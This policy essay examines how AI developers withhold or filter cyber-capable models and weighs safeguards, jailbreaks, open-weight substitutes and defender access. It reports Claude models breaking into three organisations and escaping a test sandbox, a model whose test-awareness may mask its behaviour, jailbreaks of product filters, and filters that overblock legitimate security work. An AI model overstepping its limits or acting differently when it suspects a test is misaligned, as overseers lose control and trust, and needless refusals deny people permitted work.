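The developer of a hosted model can also repair its safeguards after release. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's filter within days of launch, which led to the US export order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. US government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

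Developers can fix only the bypasses they know about, and attackers have good reason to keep theirs secret. Attackers can also switch to products with weaker safeguards. In August, hackers got the coding agent Cursor to attack seven companies, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

### Legitimate work that the filter blocked

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This figure covers all the blocked subjects and does not separate mistaken blocks from correct ones. It is also a poor measure of the effect on security professionals. If, hypothetically, 4% of all sessions involved security work, the filter could interrupt every one of them and stay below 5%. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that his routine work on detecting and investigating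 break-ins went to Opus 4.8.

The system card reports that Fable 5 wrongly refused 0.01% of requests through the programming interface. Anthropic measured this rate on harmless questions about the general subjects of its usage policy, such as violence, so it is not an error rate for the cybersecurity filter.

Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because getting a request just past the filter's edge unlocks only work that is probably harmless. Anthropic classifies all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor. The classifier it added after Amazon's report made the overblocking worse by flagging more ordinary coding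 and debugging.

A wide margin also let Anthropic release the model sooner. The company wrote in the system card that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch quickly, and would make the filter more precise afterwards. It chose to give most users the model in June rather than wait for a more accurate filter, even though this meant blocking some legitimate work that resembles hacking.

Zvi Mowshowitz defends that choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the realistic alternative to Fable 5 was Opus 4.8 all the time, not an unfiltered Mythos 5. Users who get Opus in 5% of sessions are therefore better off than users who get it in all of them. This is hard to dispute for users who are not attackers, but it leaves out what happens when the filter fails. Someone who gets past the filter has a far better exploit writer than Opus 4.8, and nobody outside the partner programme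 would have had access to that model if Anthropic had kept waiting.

Anthropic reduced the overblocking in Fable 5.2, which it released alongside Mythos 5.2 on November 9. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In the invented example, this would be like cutting the strict filter's wrongly blocked requests from 99,900 to about 40,000 while still stopping 99% of the attackers' requests.

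The number of blocks cannot confirm this by itself, because it would also fall if Anthropic had made the filter more lenient, or if security professionals had stopped bringing work they expected the filter to block. A convincing test would run both versions of the filter on the same attacks and the same legitimate requests, and report both error rates.

Anthropic also offers a way to avoid the problem of judging requests. Business customers it has not vetted for direct access to Mythos 5.2 can still use the model through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. These customers get the restricted model's help with repairs but cannot ask it for anything they like.

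Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is now only slightly better at hacking than its public model, Opus 5.5. On a test with 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Mediasat notes that Anthropic rates the two about equal on its other cybersecurity tests. Since anyone can sign up for Opus 5.5, safeguards rather than a lack of ability now keep the public from most of what Mythos 5.2 can do.

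### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. It is "Critical" if it can write working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release.

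OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical, but it sells Astra to the public and reserves Cyber for vetted customers. The rating describes what a model can do without safeguards, which helps explain the different treatment. When Astra did not refuse the hacking tasks, it scored nearly as well as GPT-6 Cyber. Like Anthropic with Mythos 5, OpenAI is therefore withholding the unrestricted form of a Critical model more than the model itself.

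The safeguards on the two products can fail in different ways. If someone published a universal jailbreak for Astra, anyone with an account could use most of the ability behind its rating. GPT-6 Cyber refuses fewer requests, so its main protection is the check on who its customers are. Judging how dangerous it is to release a Critical model requires knowing how well these protections work.

OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August because it could not rule out critical abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It is very hard to end such a delay by showing that the model is harmless, since a model may fail a hacking test only because the testers used it badly. Showing that the safeguards hold is more practical, though the tests on Fable 5 showed that this has uncertainties too.

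Anthropic's ratings do not correspond to OpenAI's. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in its own Tier 1, below the tier for models that can run complete cyber operations by themselves and develop new methods of attack. It still added the strict filter because the model had done so well on the tests. A developer's rating is therefore a poor guide to how it will release a model, and is even less useful for comparing companies.

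Filters on users' requests also do little to stop a model from breaking rules by itself, since the user's request may be harmless. On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

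### Anthropic's delays in November

Worries about people misusing models and about models acting without permission both contributed to the delays that Amodei announced on November 30. In his essay, he treats these as separate problems. He writes that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether a developer loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

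Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic paused general releases, postponed pretraining, and limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The pause on releases addresses misuse and lasts until Anthropic has better classifiers to detect it. The limit on employees mainly addresses the model's own behaviour, since Anthropic can already identify its employees and has less reason to fear that they will attack someone.

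The six-week delay in pretraining addresses both worries. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to set up systems that better protect model weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Alignment work is meant to keep a model within its instructions. Protecting the weights helps prevent misuse, because a thief can run a stolen model without Anthropic's filters. In June, Anthropic conceded in the system card that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, which also contain the model's hacking skills.

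Amodei said that no specific security incident had prompted the six-week delay, according to the Associated Press report on WPXI. But on July 30 Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it found by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such disclosures.

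Anthropic's models have since improved on one relevant test. The company put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, which Help Net Security says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the models recognising tests better.

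January is the date for starting to train the next model, not for releasing the models Anthropic is holding back. Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by then. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfactory, and that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Tech Trenches still believes the delay is real, because Anthropic mentioned it in its October 26 share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. According to the prospectus, the delay was meant to protect the model weights from theft.

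Outside evaluators could partly answer the objection about who decides. Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and from SecureBio and Accenture, and has given them access similar to an employee's. METR has already used internal data and interviews to publish an estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. If Anthropic let these evaluators report whether the new protections were running and had withstood a simulated theft, outsiders would have more than the company's own judgment to rely on.

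### Conditions that outsiders could test

A condition for ending a delay is testable if it specifies what to measure, who will measure it, what result is good enough and what happens after a failure. For example, using invented numbers, a developer might promise to release a model once its filter passes two tests. An outside team with full automated access for 30 days can complete no more than 1 of 50 realistic attacks, and the filter blocks no more than 2% of 10,000 real requests from security professionals. If the filter failed either test, the developer would publish the result, improve the filter and have the team start again. Any such condition needs both tests, because a filter could pass the first by blocking everything or the second by blocking nothing.

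The developers' announcements in 2026 mostly stated a goal without saying how they would judge whether it had been met. In April, Anthropic made the general release of Mythos-class models depend on safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. When it released Fable 5, its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Nolan that the timing was largely because the company felt more confident in its guardrails. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic had no current plans to release a stronger system it called Model 2, which its staff were already using heavily. No condition was given for changing those plans. The November pause on releases is more specific, because it is tied to improving the misuse classifiers. The pretraining delay has a review date but no stated measure of progress.

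Anthropic expected Fable 5's filter to withstand several days of expert attack. This expectation came closest to a testable condition, because it specified the kind of attacker and roughly how long the filter should last. But Anthropic published it in the system card on release day, too late to serve as a commitment about when to release. Anthropic also did not define how much an expert had to achieve before the filter had failed.

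Anthropic has since proposed a way to settle that question. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what other available tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it unlocks
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first criterion if, as Anthropic says, much weaker models could do the same work. A universal jailbreak that anyone could copy from a website would score high on all four. A developer could promise to hold a model back, or withdraw it, whenever testers found a jailbreak above a certain score. Anthropic has so far promised only that it will begin deploying countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases.

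Developers have some reason to be vague about their tests. If they publish the exact test, they may end up tuning the filter to it, and attackers may learn what the test covers. They can avoid most of these problems by publishing the pass mark and keeping the test tasks secret, as examiners do.

A fixed pass mark would cause a different problem, because a bypass becomes more valuable as the model behind the filter improves. On November 9 Anthropic considered its safeguards good enough to release Fable 5.2, and three weeks later it said its classifiers fell short of what more capable models required. Both judgments can be right. A filter that withstands experts for three days may be adequate when a bypass yields a slightly better bug finder, but far too weak when it yields a model that can break into a well-defended bank unaided. The required number of days should therefore rise with the harm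 a bypass would make possible.

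## Whom does withholding delay?

A developer can add filters to its own model or withhold it, but it has no control over anyone else's. Attackers lose little when one company withholds its model if they can get a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them roughly the same capability. Premise 4 is that withholding delays the people who would do harm, so testing it requires finding out what substitutes those people can get.

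Intelligence services and organised criminals have the most alternatives. They can train a model, steal one, pay an intermediary for access, or wait for a foreign company to publish something comparable. Opportunists, such as a fraudster working alone with a downloaded copy of ARTEX, use whatever is public. Defenders without special access, such as a hospital's IT staff, also depend mostly on what is public, and they can't legally run stolen weights or buy hacked accounts as criminals do.

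The distinction between organised criminals and opportunists is not sharp. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a criminal economy with its own access brokers, payment services and marketplaces for cyber-weapons, so a small gang can buy much of what it lacks. Saxe thinks that no single task holds most of these groups back, and that AI agents they can run privately could help them with many tasks at once.

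### A model of who finds a substitute first

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey gives each group an acquisition rate, λ, which measures how quickly the group gets a substitute while the developer withholds the original. The average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 and wait 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43. Commey chose these values for illustration, since nobody has measured them.

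The rates of independent routes add up. If an intelligence service had a rate of 0.5 per year for training its own model, 0.3 for stealing one and 0.4 for getting one from a foreign release, its total rate would be 1.2 per year and its average wait would be ten months. Perfect protection against theft would lengthen that wait only to about 13 months, because the other two routes would still be open.

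A substitute also has to be good enough for the attacker's task. A model may be good at finding flaws but unable to run an intrusion by itself, so an attacker may soon have a substitute for finding flaws but wait a long time for one that can run an intrusion. A good harness can make a weaker model adequate, which is one reason Riegler and colleagues think restricting a single model is not enough.

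Commey then calculates how much time each group would have with a substitute under restriction, giving later years less weight:

Discounted time with a substitute = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Here ρ is the discount rate, 0.35 a year in the baseline. Sophisticated attackers get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90. The number of discounted years rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes, so restriction favours sophisticated attackers over defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster.

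That can be true even when withholding slows both groups. If the developer released the model to everyone immediately, each group would have 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. Withholding takes 0.77 of those years from the attackers and 0.95 from the defenders, so it delays the defenders more. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attackers would do with their lost time and how much the defenders would prevent with theirs.

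A second formula gives the capability that immediate release adds for each group by a chosen date, compared with restriction:

Capability added after t years = q × e^(−λt)

The term q measures how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. The first row below uses the baseline rates, and the other two are Commey's own examples. All three use a one-year horizon.

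| Case | Attackers' λ | Defenders' λ | Usefulness, attackers to defenders | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers slightly faster | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders much faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers faster, but the model helps them more | 2 | 0.5 | 5 to 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the last row, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds more for attackers because they get more out of the model. This case is relevant to a model whose greatest advance is in writing exploits. Opportunists find substitutes at a rate close to zero as long as nobody publishes an equivalent, so release gives them almost the full value of q. Withholding therefore takes more from them than from attackers who can find substitutes.

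### The chance that a head start succeeds

For a head start to succeed by Commey's test, defenders have to finish before both the attackers' search for a substitute and the public release. Commey assumes that the defenders' deployment also takes a random time, with rate μ. If the head start lasts τ years, then:

Chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute, however long that takes. The second is the chance that either event happens before the head start ends.

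In Commey's example, defenders are slow (μ = 0.5, an average of two years), sophisticated attackers are fast (λ = 4, an average of three months) and the head start lasts one year. The chance of success is 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 0.110. An unlimited head start would raise it only to 0.5/4.5, or about 0.111, because attackers will probably have a substitute long before the first year ends.

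The formula can also roughly estimate what Anthropic's 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 could achieve. Commey's baseline for chosen defenders is μ = 2.5, an average of just under five months. Assuming λ = 2.2 for attackers gives an average wait of five and a half months, the middle of a British government estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. With τ = 63/365, the chance of success is about 0.30.

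The remaining 70% of cases consist of about 26% in which attackers find a substitute first and 44% in which neither side has finished by day 63. Even if attackers could never find a substitute, the chance of success would be only 35%. In a hold this short, the defenders' slowness is therefore a bigger problem than the attackers' alternatives. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the chance of success to 49%, and extending the hold to the 168 days that *The Oracle's Gambit* recommends would raise it to 47%.

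The lag between model releases is only a rough stand-in for λ. An intelligence service may have its own model before anyone publishes one, while a small gang may need weeks to get a published model working. The formula also treats deployment as a single event, although Project Glasswing's partners had thousands of flaws to fix and fixed some early. It treats the head start as ending on the day of public release, but attackers got only the filtered Fable 5 that day, so defenders had longer wherever the filters worked.

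With λ = 2.2, attackers lack a substitute for the withheld system during 83% of a 63-day hold on average, but during only 40% of a one-year hold. A short hold can therefore satisfy premise 4 fairly well and still end before defenders have done much. A long hold gives defenders more time, but attackers have a substitute for a larger share of it.

### No policy is always best

Commey also asks which release policy does the most good overall, and compares four:

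- controlled access, either hosted or limited to approved users
- a defender-first window, followed by open weights with safeguards
- immediate open weights with safeguards
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions

Each policy comes out best under some assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the acquisition rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the harm from being unable to recall published weights. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

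These shares show how much of the chosen range of inputs favours each policy, not how likely each policy is to be best. Someone defending one of the policies can therefore choose ranges that favour it. When Commey narrowed the ranges, controlled access won in 7.7% of combinations. When Commey widened them, it won in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

Faster substitution by attackers weakens the case for control. Controlled access is better in 25.3% of combinations in the slowest quarter of the range for substitution, and in 12.9% in the fastest. The assumed size of the benefits people get from release has a larger effect. Controlled access is better in 31.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of that range, and in 6.5% in the highest. The decision therefore depends on premise 6 as well as premise 4.

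At the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years narrowly beats immediate release of safeguarded weights. Commey warns against reading that as a recommended length, because the model capped the window at two years and the best window was close to that limit. The comparison also doesn't fit Anthropic's decision in June well, because Commey puts hosted and approved-user access in one category. The model therefore cannot be used to compare an invitation-only Mythos Preview with a filtered Fable 5 that anyone can use.

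### How quickly substitutes appeared

Anthropic warned in April 2026 that other developers would soon have similar models, and the first arrived within weeks. On April 30, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company, in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview.

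The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack twice as often as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was also closed, so OpenAI could filter requests and ban users. A rival's hosted model shows that other companies can build the capability, but attackers still have to get past the rival's safeguards. Open weights matter more for premise 4 because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July, estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and matched each open model with the closed one it most resembled. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four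 months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

This range could be too long or too short. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so they may be somewhat better than the results suggest. But the closed models that the open ones matched all predated Mythos Preview, and AISI cautioned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

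The open models were also cheaper to use. The institute estimated that a long attempt at the simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of these models, but a criminal may accept that in order to make 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus.

A week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service, the model got a much more reassuring assessment. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, reports joint tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in Chrome. The most serious result is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

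| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at the earlier stages of building an exploit, but neither could finish one. An attacker who depended on open weights in July therefore had no model close to the best closed ones at the skill that most worried Anthropic. The single complete network attack is more troubling, because it shows that a downloadable model could complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company's network by itself once someone had got it inside. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

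The testers called the assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than the other models' scores. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. A criminal with an ordinary account would have got less from the closed models, so their practical advantage over Kimi K3 was smaller than the table suggests.

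### GLM-5.3 and the autumn of 2026

The gap in exploit writing closed soon afterwards. On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it trained specially to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Z.ai thus followed its own short defender-first plan, and it admitted that it could not control the model once the weights were public.

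On September 29, Anthropic's researchers announced that the models the company had warned about "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits without help. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it did so in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference is too small to matter. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

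Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a free competitor, so independent evidence is useful. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. The research group Epoch AI then gave it Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). For about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who merely visited a web page.

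*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the attack worked on all six Firefox releases between September 17 and October 26, and that each took GLM 5.3 12 to 48 hours. The attack also escaped the browser's sandbox, which Anthropic had left out of its April experiment on Firefox. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, so the usefulness of this capability depends heavily on the target. Even with Firefox, attackers still have to get victims to visit the page that carries the attack.

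The release of GLM-5.3's weights came about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If no sophisticated attacker had an equivalent before then and Fable 5's filters held throughout, chosen defenders working at Commey's baseline speed would have a 62% chance of finishing in time. That is twice the figure for 63 days, but it depends on two favourable assumptions that nobody can check.

How far open models now lag behind closed ones depends on the comparison. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the open model GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on an index of many hacking tests. That lag is longer than the four-month average that Epoch AI estimated for general ability in early 2026. A narrower test by the company Vals suggests a smaller gap. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on two simulated corporate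 networks, compared with 81% for the model OpenAI reserves for trusted partners, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol.

Closed models have meanwhile improved. In December AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had built with security specialists and hardened, without planting a route for the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models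 a better starting position than intended.

Attackers can therefore download a substitute for the model that Anthropic withheld in April, but perhaps not yet for the unrestricted form of the models OpenAI had in December. If downloadable models remain six to seven months behind, attackers will be able to download a substitute for those too by the middle of 2027. Each decision to withhold delays access only to that generation of models.

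### Unauthorised access, theft and distillation

Sophisticated attackers can try to get access to the withheld model rather than wait for someone to publish an equivalent, and how much they gain depends on what they take.

Unauthorised access lets intruders use the model for a while. Outsiders reportedly gained such access to Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had limited it to chosen partners. With dozens of partner organisations and many employees at each, one careless user can be enough to let an intruder in. But the developer keeps the weights and can watch for unusual activity and close the account. The intruder keeps what the model produced before then, which may include a working exploit.

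A thief who copies the weights has the model permanently, without filters or monitoring. Commey counts theft among the routes to a substitute, and Anthropic has acknowledged that a determined state could succeed. The thief still needs the hardware to run a very large model, so this route is mainly open to states and the best-funded criminals. Withholding has the least effect on this route, because the weights sit on the developer's servers whether or not the public can use the model.

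Distillation produces an imperfect copy and requires a large number of the original model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, and the suspicion is unproven. If it is correct, American developers helped create the substitute by selling access to their own models.

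Withholding blocks distillation better than theft, because a rival cannot easily collect millions of answers from a model that only vetted partners can question. Once the developer opens a public version, the rival can start collecting, though filters may keep out the most valuable hacking work. Such filtering could help explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at other tasks, a gap for which The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason. The developer therefore partly controls the acquisition rate, since a public release that ends one hold may also help rivals build the next substitute sooner.

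### Opportunists and partial delay

Supporters of withholding can accept all this and still defend premise 4. Most people who would misuse a hacking model cannot train, steal or distil one. They have to wait until somebody publishes one, so withholding still delays them even if an intelligence service can get around it. They may also be the largest group of attackers.

In the formula for the value of waiting, p is the share of harm that withholding stops, so it depends on who would do the harm. Suppose withholding stops all the harm by opportunists but only 20% of the harm by sophisticated attackers, who mostly have substitutes. If each group would cause half the harm, p is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, the value in the formula's first example. If sophisticated attackers would cause 90% of the harm, p falls to 0.28, just below the 0.3 at which another month of waiting stopped being worthwhile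 without new repairs.

Commey's results support this. Controlled access was the best policy in only 2.5% of combinations in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. The attackers' speed of substitution made less difference. A developer deciding whether to withhold therefore needs to know how much harm opportunists would do, but Commey lists this among the quantities nobody has measured.

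The FBI found mostly cheap Chinese models in the installations it analysed from the ARTEX attacks, which suggests that many attackers use whatever model is convenient rather than seek out the strongest. These attackers would probably not have gone to much trouble to get Mythos Preview. But state-aligned groups used the same program and chose some of the most serious targets, so counting attackers is a poor way to estimate harm.

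Once somebody publishes an equivalent, withholding the original no longer gives much protection against opportunists. Opportunists don't need their own hardware. Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, combine two known flaws into an exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

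Safeguards in an open model might still deter casual users, and Commey's baseline assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. GLM-5.3's safeguards appear weaker than that. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass them between 64% and 100% of the time. The deterrence and bypass rates measure different things, since some people give up without trying a bypass. But safeguards that simple techniques can usually bypass will not hold back anyone who has read about those techniques.

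The months since August come closest to testing what happens when everyone gets such a model. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that little had changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, there would have been more break-ins, but the world would have been "more or less fine". A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called Black October. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is now nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" understates a costly period of repairs.

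If Lambert is right, the monthly harm from a public release, h, was lower than Anthropic feared, so there was less harm for any hold to prevent. But the world was better prepared when GLM-5.3 was released in late August than it had been in April, because Glasswing's partners had been finding and fixing flaws for about 20 weeks. Some of the calm in September may have resulted from that work, and some may have occurred only because attackers needed time to learn the new model. The October disclosures are hard to interpret too, because a published vulnerability may be one that a defender found first.

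Publication also affected the defenders whom Anthropic had left out. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access, and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly recommend open-weight models as a hedge for countries that depend on foreign AI companies. In Commey's terms, an open release raises the acquisition rates of both attackers and defenders, and the defenders with the fewest other ways to get access gain the most.

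Withholding a model at the level of Mythos Preview probably delayed most opportunists until late August, and it may have delayed some sophisticated attackers for part of that time. Continuing to withhold such a model in September would have stopped very little misuse, because anyone willing to download GLM-5.3 could by then get the capability that way.

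## What defenders do with a head start

Anthropic's partners had Claude Mythos Preview for about 20 weeks before anyone could download an equivalent. Premise 5 is that defenders use such a lead to make attacks harder. This premise fails if the developer picks defenders who can do little with the model, or if the defenders find flaws much faster than anyone repairs them.

### Differential access

Differential access means shaping who can use a model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Policy researchers had worked the idea out by June 2025, ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A developer has three broad options:

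- **Promote access:** open the model to everyone, or push defenders to adopt it with subsidies and support. This suits modest capabilities.
- **Manage access:** admit verified users and control what each of them may do. This suits capabilities of medium or fairly high risk.
- **Deny by default:** admit a few defenders after strict vetting or, in the extreme case, only the developer and governments. This suits a model that could give its users the hacking power of a state.

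The choice of who gets early access depends on how capable the model is, what the developer wants to protect, and who the defenders are. A defender is mature if it can use the model well and keep intruders away from it, and critical if many other people depend on it. A browser maker is both, so it is an easy choice. A hospital is also critical, but it may have only two people looking after all its computers, and an intruder could get access to the model through the hospital. A developer can still help the hospital indirectly by giving the model to the company that makes the hospital's workstations, or by having specialists use the model to test the hospital's network and report the gaps.

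The choice also depends on substitutes. Once open-weight models match a capability, promoting access makes more sense than restricting it.

### Who gets in, and on what terms

The schemes of the three largest American developers differ most in whom they admit. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself, beginning with about 50 organisations and later adding about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). Google's Fairwind Program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026).

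OpenAI also admits individuals. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified people and hundreds of teams. In November the company still put membership of Daybreak, the successor scheme, in the "thousands", according to Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*

Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical work, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. OpenAI's check on individuals is lighter, requiring a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes (Willison, 2026). Max Justicz, a robotics startup co-founder who looks for security flaws as a hobby, told Fernholz that a photo of a driving licence was enough. OpenAI also monitors use and asks for legal attestations, and since September it has required individual members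 to log in with hardware security keys. An ID check doesn't show what a user intends, so it probably works mainly as a deterrent. Someone who attacks a bank through a verified account has already given their name and photo, unless the ID was stolen.

All three companies limit members to defensive work and research, but that work can include exploiting flaws. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need AI agents that can attack, just as companies have long hired people to break into their systems to test them. Fairwind partners may simulate attacks, take software apart and analyse malware, but only their own security staff may use the model.

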